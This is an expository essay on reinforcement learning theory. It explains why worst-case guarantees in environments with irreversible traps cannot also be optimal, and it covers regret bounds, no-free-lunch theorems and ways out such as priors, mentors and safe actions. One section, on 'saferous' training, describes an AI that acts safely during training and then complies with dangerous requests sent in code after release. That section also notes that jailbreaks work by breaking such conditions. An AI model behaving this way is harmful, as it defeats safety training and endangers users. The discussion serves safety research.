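# Why worst-case safety guarantees must give up optimality: the impossibility results and the weaker guarantees that remain

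## Agents, environments and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent doesn't know beforehand how its environment works. It tries actions, observes the results, and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Theorists try to prove guarantees about such agents, and the most demanding kind is the worst-case guarantee, a bound that holds in every environment of a stated class, not just on average over the class.

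Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain when some mistakes are permanent. An agent that must try an action to learn its effects may learn them too late, and no policy does well in every environment. So some part of the guarantee must be weakened. Researchers disagree about which part, and the disagreement is hard to judge without exact definitions.

### The agent and its environment

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step the trip takes. At each step the robot observes its position, chooses an action such as turning left, and receives its reward. It then observes its new position and chooses again.

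A policy is a rule for choosing actions. "Always take the shortest street" is a policy for the robot. The rule may depend on everything that has happened so far, so even a learning agent, whose behavior changes as it gathers data, follows one fixed policy. The value of a policy is the reward an agent can expect from following it. If a quiet route always takes the robot 20 steps, the policy of using that route has a value of 80 points per trip.

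Many theorists also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is a fixed factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, 100 points due in ten steps are worth about 35 points now. Discounting gives the agent what Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call an effective horizon, beyond which rewards matter little to it. For γ = 0.9, everything later than 44 steps ahead carries less than 1% of the total weight. A disaster after that point barely changes the value of a policy, so the choice of γ affects how safe the agent is.

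The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving between states that depend only on the present state and action. A robot on a street grid fits the model if its chance of reaching the next corner depends on where it stands and which way it turns, but not on how it got there. Some environments cannot be described with a finite set of states. Cohen and colleagues imagine one that gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current time step.

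### The three parts of a guarantee

Regret is the reward a comparison policy earns minus the reward the agent earns over the same period. If always taking the quiet route earns 8,000 points in 100 trips and a learning robot earns 7,400, the robot's regret is 600.

Anyone who states a guarantee has to fix the class of environments it covers, the policy with which to compare the agent, and the error or probability of failure that remains acceptable. A well-known theorem by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, shows all three at work. Their class contains every MDP with S states, A actions and a finite diameter D. To find the diameter, take each pair of states, ask how long the quickest policy needs on average to get from one to the other, and keep the longest of these times. Their comparison policy is the one with the highest long-run average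 reward. As for the error, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of their algorithm after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Because of the square root, the bound grows more slowly than T, so regret per step goes to zero as T increases. Theorists call this sublinear regret.

Cohen and colleagues examine a guarantee called asymptotic optimality, which covers a far larger class of environments, namely all computable ones, whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. It requires the agent's shortfall in value to go to zero with probability 1. Its weakness is that it measures the shortfall only against the best that anyone could do from the agent's current situation. If the agent has fallen into a pit with no way out, the best policy from there earns nothing either, so the shortfall is zero and the agent counts as optimal.

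The same issue arises for regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, where one leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the agent chooses Hell while the comparison policy chooses Heaven. If each earns rewards along its own path, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1, which is nearly the maximum. If we instead evaluate the comparison policy at each step in the agent's current state, the agent accumulates no regret once it is in Hell. Jaksch and colleagues use the first method and note that some earlier work used the second. Under the second method, a guarantee of low regret can therefore hold even for an agent that ends up in Hell, which is impossible under the first.

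Another standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines an algorithm as PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it delivers a policy whose value is within ε of the best after a stated number of attempts. Here ε is the largest shortfall accepted when the guarantee holds, and δ is the largest accepted probability that it fails.

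### Traps, catastrophes and recoverable environments

A trap, such as hell, is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which reward is permanently low. A catastrophe is an error of any size that no later action can repair. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues count medical errors and car crashes as catastrophes, along with loss of control over AI, because a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

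An irreversible change is a catastrophe only if the agent cannot recover the reward it lost. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which nobody can undo but people who like cream do not mind. If the states after an irreversible change are as rewarding as those before it, the change does not lead to a trap.

In a recoverable, or "communicating", environment, the agent can reach every state from every other. For finite MDPs, this is equivalent to having a finite diameter, as Jaksch and colleagues define it. Such an environment has no traps, but its diameter can be arbitrarily large. If the way back from some state takes ten million steps, an agent that runs for one million steps is no better off than it would be in a trap. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret that grows with the diameter. For any algorithm,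 there is an MDP of diameter D on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T), provided T is large enough. Even so, regret theory still commonly assumes that the environment is communicating, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) contains bounds in terms of the diameter.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. A robot helicopter that has crashed, for example, cannot take off again to try something else. But they also think it too strict to require that the agent can always return to its starting state, since there is nearly always a tiny chance of an accident. They require only that it can return with a probability that the user sets.

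### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Much of this literature states the no-traps assumption with the word "ergodic", which has two meanings. In the first, an environment is ergodic if some suitable policy leads from any state to any other. This is just recoverability, and Moldovan and Abbeel gloss it as the condition that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". (Some authors, Jaksch and colleagues among them, reserve the word for a stronger condition, on which *any* policy, however foolish, sooner or later visits every state.)

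In the second sense, a reward process is ergodic if the average over time for a single agent equals the average over many agents at a single moment. Russian roulette, an example in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), shows how the two averages can differ. If many people play one round each, one in six of them dies, but a single person who keeps playing indefinitely dies with probability 1.

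The average across players can differ from the average for one player over time, even when nobody can die. Baumann and colleagues describe a game in which a player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth across players grows by 5% a round. But after two rounds, a player who started with 100 has 225, 90, 90 or 36, and three of these four equally likely results are losses. The most likely outcome shrinks by about 5% a round, while the average rises because a shrinking share of players win increasingly large amounts.

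Neither meaning implies the other. An agent that stays in its first state forever and gets the same reward at every step can never reach another state, yet its average reward over time equals the average over many such agents. Conversely, suppose an open door joins two rooms, and an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in the first room and 0 in the second. This environment is recoverable. But if a coin toss decides where each of many agents starts, and all of them follow the policy "stay put", the average reward across agents is one half, while each agent gets either 1 forever or 0 forever.

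Baumann and colleagues prove that the averages do agree in the long run for a finite MDP with a fixed policy if the agent always ends up moving among the same set of states, wherever it starts, without being locked into a fixed cycle. A reachable fatal state breaks this condition whenever the agent also has some chance of surviving indefinitely elsewhere. If death is eventually certain, as in roulette, the long-run averages may agree only because every run ends in death.

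### How a good average can hide a catastrophe

The delivery robot has a second route. It takes 10 steps instead of 20, but it passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. If the robot is working at the start of a trip, the crowded route averages about 89 points and the quiet route 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so over 23 or more trips the quiet route has the higher expected total.

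An agent's chance of surviving a run is the product of its chances of surviving each step, so even a small constant risk per step makes destruction nearly certain over a long enough run. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) concludes from this kind of calculation that one should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That follows if the agent keeps running the same risk, but not if the risk falls quickly enough as the agent learns. For example, if the chance of death at step t is 1/(t + 1)², the agent has a 50% chance of surviving forever.

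However, an agent can be almost certain to die eventually even if its risk of death at each step falls toward zero. Suppose the chance of death at step t is 1/(t + 1) for an agent that has survived so far. Its chance of surviving T steps is then 1/(T + 1), or about 0.1% after 1,000 steps. The ordinary way to score this agent is to add up its chances of surviving each step and compare the sum with that of a policy that never fails. Its total regret after 1,000 steps is about 6.5, or 0.0065 per step, and the figure per step keeps falling. The agent therefore meets the standard of sublinear regret even though it has almost certainly died.

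Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore set a stricter goal, subconstant regret, which requires the *total* regret to go to zero as the planned running time T grows. The reward at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the rewards is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

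The word "planned" is essential because regret against a policy that never fails cannot shrink within a single run, since nothing undoes a risk already taken. But an agent that knows it will run for longer can be more careful at every step. If it accepts an extra risk of 1/T² per step, its total extra risk is at most 1/T, which approaches zero as T grows. If it accepts 1/T per step, the risks add up to about 1 however large T becomes, and its chance of survival approaches about 37%, even though its average regret still goes to zero. The agent with 0.999 survival per step is an example of this second case, with T = 1,000. The boundary between agents that become safe over long runs and those that do not lies somewhere between these two rates.

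Sublinear regret can still be a useful guarantee in environments with traps, depending on what the regret measures. In Heaven and Hell, if the agent and the comparison policy each earn rewards along their own path, an agent that enters Hell with probability p at the first step has an expected regret of p · (T − 1). That is sublinear only if p goes to zero as T grows, so here sublinear regret already requires the agent to avoid the trap. Subconstant regret is needed where lasting damage does not reduce later rewards, as when the score is a survival probability at each step.

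A designer who wants a provable guarantee in a world with traps can shrink the class of environments the guarantee covers, compare the agent with a less ambitious policy, or accept a larger error or probability of failure.

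## Why no agent can promise both safety and optimality in every environment

A learning agent has to guess what its actions will do in new situations from the ones it has already met. The no-free-lunch theorems show that if we assume nothing about the environment, no method of guessing is better than any other. The theorems themselves are only about errors, but in an environment with traps, one wrong guess can make the agent lose all the reward it would have earned later. This makes it easy to prove that no agent can guarantee both safety and near-optimal reward in every environment.

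### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, studied algorithms that see some inputs with their correct labels and then have to label the rest. Every algorithm has the same error rate on the inputs it has not seen when the rate is averaged over all possible labelings, each weighted equally. With two labels, that rate is one half. An algorithm that picks the rule that best fits its examples therefore does no better on new inputs, on average, than one that picks the rule that fits them worst.

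The proof works by counting the rules that fit what the learner has observed. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in which inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that inputs 4, 8 and 11 have outputs 4, 8 and 11, and has to predict the output for input 0. The obvious rule, that output equals input, predicts 0, but the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the numbers starting again from 0 after 18, fits just as well and predicts 9. In all, 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them predict each possible output for input 0. More observations wouldn't help, because even after the learner has seen the outputs for every other input, one fitting rule remains for each of the 19 possible outputs.

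*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar result for search, where a program looks for the input that maximizes an unknown function by evaluating inputs one at a time. Any two methods that never repeat an input find equally good values after the same number of evaluations, on average over all functions on a finite set. Moving toward higher values works no better on average than moving toward lower ones, because in most of these functions the value at one input is unrelated to the values at neighboring inputs.

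Both theorems concern averages over problems, and an algorithm with a poor average might still have an acceptable worst case. A textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David rules this out. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) restates it in a general form. For any algorithm that learns to assign one of two labels and sees at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is some correct labeling and some distribution of inputs for which its error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. We fix the algorithm first and then choose the labeling on which it does worst, so the only remaining average is over the random draw of examples.

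The worst-case theorem follows from the average one. Suppose there are twice as many possible inputs as examples, all equally likely to come up. At least half of the inputs never appear among the examples, and on those the error rate averages 1/2 across all labelings. The overall error rate therefore averages at least 1/4, so at least one labeling has a mean error rate of at least 1/4. Let q be the probability that the error rate for this labeling is 1/8 or more. The error rate is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the others, so its mean is at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since the mean is at least 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

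The number of examples needed for the theorem to stop applying grows very fast with the number of input features. Thirty yes-or-no features give about 1.07 billion possible inputs, so a learner that assumes nothing needs more than half a billion examples.

### The reply that the world is structured

The usual reply is that nobody needs an algorithm that works for every conceivable labeling. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives this reply to people who think the theorems rule out general intelligence. The argument is that a general AI has to perform well only in our universe, which has laws that make it far from random. It doesn't matter if the AI would do badly in universes without such laws.

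The reply succeeds against that argument. Learning algorithms do beat chance on real data, so the data must have some structure that they exploit. But a guarantee requires knowing what that structure is and how much of it there is.

Suzuki and Wang partly answer the question of how much structure is needed. They agree with the common objection that real inputs are not all equally likely, so they replace the number of possible inputs with an effective number, based on Rényi entropy, that is small when most of the probability falls on few inputs. They then prove a new no-free-lunch theorem, in which learning fails in the worst case if the number of examples is below half the largest effective number allowed. Structure of this kind therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but some are still required. They also point out that estimating the entropy reliably takes at least as much data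 as successful learning does, so a designer can't use a small sample to check in advance that the world is structured enough.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience cannot fully justify our beliefs about the structure, because predicting which kind of problem will come next from the problems met so far is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They use a toy model of evolution to illustrate that selection cannot produce a useful bias unless the first population already had one. Each creature in an infinite population computes some fixed rule from the 19-number example, and it survives a day only if its output equals its input. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all handle those inputs correctly. But if every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new input.

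One proposal starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computer program as a possible predictor and gives more weight to shorter ones. Another predictor can provably do substantially better only if its code already contains information about the data that Solomonoff induction lacks. This is probably the best general defense of learning, but it is weaker than a safety guarantee in several ways. No computer can carry out the method exactly. The theorem compares the method with other predictors and doesn't limit how often they are all wrong. The bound also applies to probabilistic forecasts, which let a predictor hedge. Any predictor that must choose 0 or 1 each time will be wrong at every step on some sequence. An agent facing an irreversible choice is in the same position because it must commit to one action.

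### Safety training that fits two opposite rules

The same ambiguity affects the training of AI systems to behave safely. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" to mean safe while a given condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but fails after release, every training example of safe behavior is also an example of saferous behavior, so the examples alone can't determine which of the two rules the system has learned. For example, if the condition is that users write their requests in ordinary prose, a system that has learned the saferous rule refuses every dangerous request in training, then complies when someone sends one in code.

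The example is a variant of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" so that all the evidence for emeralds being green was also evidence for their being grue. Like the puzzle, it proves only that the unwanted rule is possible. A learner biased toward short rules would prefer "safe" to "saferous" if "safe" were shorter in the language it uses to represent rules. There is also some evidence from practice, as Ebtekar and colleagues note that most jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to ignore its safety training, can be seen as making such a condition fail.

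Adding more training examples in which the condition holds doesn't help. The designer needs an example in which it fails, but a designer who doesn't know the condition may not get one until after release. The designer can retrain the system if the result is an offensive joke, but if the result is irreversible, the example comes too late to help.

### Heaven or Hell

The choice between Heaven and Hell gives the simplest proof that an agent can learn too late. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the example to Hutter (2005). In environment 1, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell, while in environment 2 the actions are reversed. The rewards are again 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, but here they start with the first action, so that action determines the reward for all T steps.

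Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so under any policy it chooses action 1 with the same probability p in both. It enters Hell with probability 1 − p in environment 1 and p in environment 2, so its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first and pT in the second. These add up to T, so the expected regret in the worse environment is at least T/2. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected regret by tossing a fair coin, which makes the expected regret T/2 in both environments.

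This is linear regret, and the agent loses half of all possible reward on average no matter how long it runs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in every environment in the class. No class that contains this pair is learnable, and that includes the class of all computable environments.

More intelligence would not change the result. Osband and Van Roy (2016) point out in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* that the agent may know everything about the problem except which of two actions is right. If each is equally likely to be right, no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2, however much memory or computing power it has, because the agent can get the one missing bit of information only by making the choice.

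### Why traps make ignorance expensive

In ordinary learning problems, a learner can eventually overcome the limits described by the no-free-lunch theorems with more data. The textbook theorem no longer applies once the learner has seen enough of the inputs, and each mistake before then is only one wrong answer. An agent in a trap, however, gets the observation that would correct its mistake only by suffering the loss.

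Suppose an agent must pass through ten rooms in a row. Each room has two doors, one leading to the next room and the other into a trap, with nothing to indicate which is which. There are 1,024 ways to arrange the traps, and any fixed plan gets through in exactly one of them. An agent that has survived nine rooms still knows nothing about the tenth, because half of the arrangements that fit its experience put the trap on the left. If a wrong door took away only one point and didn't end the run, the agent would start with the same ignorance but lose five points on average, and none on a second run through the same rooms.

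David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher quoted by AISafety.info, draws almost the opposite lesson from the no-free-lunch theorems. In his view, worst-case problems are too easy to be interesting, because a brute-force search through all the options is already optimal in the worst case. That holds when trying an option is harmless, but an agent facing a trap can't search by brute force, because it would have to enter the trap to rule that option out.

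Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that most algorithms with formal regret bounds rely on trying everything. They call this optimism under uncertainty, meaning that the agent treats an untested action as promising and makes up for bad results later. Where some errors are irreparable, they argue that the agent should do the opposite and prefer inaction when the evidence is insufficient.

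### What a safe option costs

In the basic Heaven or Hell problem, the agent must pick a door and cannot choose to do nothing. Real agents often have a cautious option, so we should work out how much one would help.

We can give the agent a third action, "wait", which yields a reward of 1/2 per step, leaves the agent where it is and reveals nothing about which environment it is in. The best policy still averages a reward of 1 per step. The designer now requires the agent's chance of entering Hell to be at most δ in both environments.

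Let a be the probability that the agent eventually stops waiting and takes action 1, and b the probability that it stops and takes action 2. Neither probability depends on the environment, because the agent observes the same things in both environments while it waits. Action 2 leads to Hell in environment 1, and action 1 leads to Hell in environment 2, so a and b must both be at most δ to meet the designer's demand.

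In environment 1 the agent reaches Heaven with probability a, and then averages at most 1 per step. Otherwise it either waits to the end and averages 1/2, or it waits for a while, enters Hell and averages less than 1/2. Its expected average reward is therefore at most

a · 1 + (1 − a) · 1/2 = (1 + a)/2 ≤ (1 + δ)/2.

The same bound holds in environment 2, with b in place of a. For δ = 1%, the bound is 0.505, while the optimum is 1. The agent's regret is at least 0.495 per step, and running for longer doesn't reduce it.

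The agent can't guarantee an average reward of even 0.505 in both environments. Each step in Heaven gives 1/2 more reward than waiting, but the choice that leads to Heaven in one environment leads to Hell in the other, where each step gives 1/2 less. The average rewards in the two environments therefore always add up to 1, so the lower of them is at most 1/2. The agent can get that much by waiting forever, so allowing it a 1% risk of catastrophe doesn't improve the average reward it can guarantee.

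How much reward an agent gives up for safety depends on the reward for the safe action. If waiting yields s per step, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of s + δ(1 − s) on the expected average reward. With δ = 1%, the bound is 0.901 when s = 0.9, so a safe agent loses little, but only 0.109 when s = 0.1. An agent that ignored the limit δ and tossed a coin to choose between the two risky actions would have an expected average of 0.5 in both environments and a 50% chance of Hell. When the safe action yields little reward, a designer has to choose between a good expected reward and a low probability of catastrophe.

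The example rests on four assumptions:

- The guarantee has to cover both environments, and the limit δ applies in each of them, not just on average.
- The agent cannot leave Hell.
- The agent knows from the start that waiting is safe.
- Waiting reveals nothing, and the agent has no other source of information, such as earlier data, advice or a resemblance to familiar situations.

The conflict depends largely on the last assumption. Suppose each step of waiting gives the agent a hint, which points to the right action 60% of the time, independently of earlier hints. The agent waits until one action has 12 more hints than the other, then takes that action. Its chance of entering Hell is about 0.8% in either environment, which is within the limit. It waits for about 59 steps on average, so its expected average reward over a run of 10,000 steps is about 0.99. Weak evidence is therefore enough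 to remove nearly all of the conflict, provided the agent can collect it safely.

Liaw and Plaut prove a related theorem in a more realistic model. At each step their agent receives an input and either abstains, earning 0 and learning nothing, or commits to an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, so that the policy can't suddenly go from good to disastrous.

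Suppose that the run lasts T steps and that every input lies at distance T from the familiar ones. The agent can't rule out that committing earns 1 everywhere, or that the reward for committing falls steadily with distance, reaching 1 − LT at the inputs it receives. If it ever commits, it may lose LT − 1 in a single step. If it never does, it may give up a reward of 1 at every step. Both losses grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, even though this model has no traps.

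Liaw and Plaut have a positive result for conditions less severe than inputs that get stranger as the planned run gets longer. If the inputs come from any fixed distribution, their cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret by committing only when an input is within a limited distance of what is familiar. Caution is necessary for this, since they also prove that an algorithm that always commits at its first step, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough.

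### Four ways out

Since the impossibility follows from the assumptions, a designer can avoid it by changing one of them. Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by whether it assumes that errors are recoverable, gives the agent prior knowledge, or lets the agent ask for help. Prior knowledge can mean either a probability distribution over environments or a set of actions known to be safe, so the designer has four options.

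**One option is to assume that mistakes are recoverable.** If the agent could get from Hell back to the original choice in D steps, it could try action 1 and switch if that turned out to be wrong. Its regret would then be at most D + 1, however long it ran. Osband and Van Roy note that every algorithm with sublinear regret in a single unbroken run needs some such assumption. The strongest they list is that every policy can reach every state. The weakest allows some states that the agent cannot keep returning to, as long as it can move freely among the rest. The condition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* doesn't involve states. It requires that, even after the worst possible behavior, switching to the best policy recovers nearly all of the value, with a shortfall that vanishes over time. Under this condition, and with suitable discounting, an agent whose expected shortfall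 from the best policy goes to zero also has sublinear regret. The assumption is false wherever there are real traps, and Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated in such environments.

A designer who assigns environment 1 a prior probability of 99.5% can let the agent take action 1 immediately. Averaged over the prior, the chance of Hell is 0.5% and the expected reward is 0.995 per step, so the agent is both safe and close to optimal. In environment 2, however, the same agent is certain to enter Hell. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the prior, and the counting argument gives no reason to prefer one prior to another.

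If a mentor knows the environment, the agent can ask one question to learn which door leads to Heaven and which to Hell, without having to try the wrong one. But most environments contain far more unfamiliar situations than a mentor has time for, so the agent must also apply an answer from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues note that without this local generalization, an agent can't avoid catastrophe even with a mentor.

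**An agent can start from actions known to be safe.** The agent in the worked example knows that waiting is safe, but this helps little because it gives the agent no information about the other two actions. To do better, an agent needs a way to extend what it knows. According to Liaw and Plaut, work on safe fallback actions generally assumes that a single step can do only limited harm, and that the fallback exceeds the safety requirement by a known margin, which the agent can use up on experiments. Liaw and Plaut put no limit on the harm. They instead assume that rewards change gradually, so their agent can begin close to what it knows and judge from the results how far it can go.

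## The view that agents should learn the best policy and treat mistakes as recoverable

Most theorists who prove regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This assumption lets them prove that the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy, even if the agent has no prior, no mentor and no list of safe actions.

The best argument for the assumption is that a designer can often make it true. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that tasks with resets, such as Atari games or balancing a pole on a cart, start the agent in a region where it can always get back to where it was. An engineer can also restart a helicopter simulator after a crash or restore a sandboxed computer from a backup. If the agent can restart at any time, the diameter is at most one step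 plus the longest average time it needs to get from the start to any other state, so adding a restart button can give even an environment full of traps a small diameter.

Cohen and colleagues, who criticize the assumption, observe that parents similarly try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of traps: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time the protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

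### How an optimistic agent learns

The regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues applies to an algorithm named UCRL2, which works in episodes. At the start of each episode, it uses its data to estimate the mean reward of every action in every state and the probability of each possible next state. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, with wider margins for actions it has rarely tried. UCRL2 then selects, from the many MDPs that fit within these margins, the one in which the best policy would earn the most per step, and follows that policy. The episode ends when UCRL2 has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together.

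If the selected MDP is accurate, the agent earns close to the maximum. If the MDP is too optimistic, the agent earns less than predicted, and the new data narrow the margins that allowed the error. By then, though, the agent may have reached a bad part of the environment, and returning can take up to D steps on average. This is why the bound, 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)), is proportional to the diameter.

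Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T, and the bound is informative only if it is below T. The table shows how many steps this requires in an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, with δ = 1%.

| Diameter D | Steps before the bound falls below T | Time at one step per second | Time at a million steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 billion | 37 years | 20 minutes |
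| 100 | 140 billion | 4,400 years | 39 hours |
| 1,000 | 16 trillion | 510,000 years | 6 months |
| 1,000,000 | 23 quintillion | 720 billion years | 720,000 years |

A fast simulator can run enough steps to make the guarantee useful for small diameters, but a physical robot would wear out first. Over a billion steps, the bound is vacuous for any diameter above about 9. For a diameter of 10, guaranteeing an average regret below 0.1 per step takes about 300 billion steps, according to a formula that Jaksch and colleagues derive from the bound.

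These numbers are upper limits, and later proofs have lowered them. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a bound of order √(D · Γ · S · A · T), ignoring logarithms, for a variant of the algorithm. Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. If we also ignore constants, the number of steps needed falls from D²S²A to DΓSA. For a diameter of a million and Γ = 10, it falls from 400 trillion to 400 million.

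The dependence on D can't fall much further, because the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues, 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T), also grows with the square root of D. That bound is small, however, at only 1.5% of T for the shortest run it covers, T = DSA.

On very long runs, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, but the known bounds still depend on the diameter D. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* shows that the unavoidable factor in front of the logarithm is at most 16 · Z · D³/Δ², where Z is the number of state-action pairs and Δ is the gap in average reward between the best policies and the next best.

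The diameter can also exaggerate the difficulty, because a remote corner may take a million steps to reach and contain nothing of value. In *REGAL* (2012), Bartlett and Tewari therefore replace D with a smaller quantity, the span, which measures how much more total reward an optimal agent would collect by starting in the best state instead of the worst. A remote corner that the agent never needs to visit adds little to the span.

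But the span doesn't help with places that are nearly traps. If the agent needs D steps on average to escape from one, and each step inside earns 0 points instead of 1, then an agent that starts there loses D points on average, so the span is as large as the escape time. The agent must also know an upper limit on the span beforehand. Bartlett and Tewari proposed a variant that doesn't need this knowledge, but in 2018 Fruit and colleagues reported a major flaw in its proof.

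### Unreachable states and traps

An environment can have an infinite diameter without containing a trap. In the video game Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and some arrangements of bricks can't be reached from the full wall. A designer who lists every conceivable arrangement as a state gets an infinite diameter, even though the unreachable states are harmless. Fruit and colleagues consider such states so common that the assumption of a communicating environment is "rarely verified in practice".

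When some states are unreachable, the regret of UCRL2 and similar algorithms grows linearly, because they treat a state they have never visited as if it offered the maximum reward and keep searching for a way to reach it. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, rules out a transition it has never observed once it has tried the relevant action often enough, though it checks again from time to time. In a simulated taxi task with 100 unreachable states out of 500, the older algorithm's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task. TUCRL's regret bound depends only on the diameter of the part of the environment the agent can reach.

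That bound doesn't apply to environments with traps, because it requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. An optimistic agent is even drawn toward traps, because it treats a trap it has not yet entered like any other unvisited state.

Fruit and colleagues also prove that the agent can't settle such questions once and for all. In their example, an action leads to a better state with a small probability ε, which may be zero. The best policy earns an average of 1 per step if ε is above zero and 1/2 otherwise. An agent that has tried the action a thousand times without success can't tell whether ε is zero. They show that no algorithm can both find the better state in time polynomial in 1/ε whenever it is reachable and keep its regret logarithmic when it isn't. TUCRL keeps checking, so its regret grows like the square root of T, which is acceptable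 when a failed check wastes only time.

### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal than low regret, and theorists can use it to cover environments with traps. It has no deadline, and it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two forms of it. Let d(t) be the agent's shortfall at step t, which is the highest value any policy could have from that point minus the value of the agent's own policy.

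- **Strong asymptotic optimality** requires d(t) to go to zero in every environment of the class.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality** requires the average of d(1), …, d(t) to go to zero in every environment of the class.

In random environments, or for agents that act at random, this has to happen with probability 1.

A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a choice between two levers that give rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose the agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and its average shortfall goes to zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, however late, so it is not strongly optimal.

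Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They consider only deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history.

No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. Long runs of "down" lower the agent's value by a fixed amount, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making them after some step T. Now consider another computable environment that is identical until T, after which a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that run, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

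They also show that no computable policy is weakly optimal. If a computer can calculate the agent's next action, a computable environment can do the same calculation and give a reward of 1 only for other actions, so the agent never receives any reward. Their last result is that if the discount weight of step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age, no policy of any kind they consider is weakly optimal. To learn about events so far ahead, the agent would have to spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

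Lattimore and Hutter find a weakly optimal agent for ordinary discounting by a constant factor, though no computer could run it. The agent goes through a list of all environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its observations. At step k, it also starts a burst of random exploration with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k steps.

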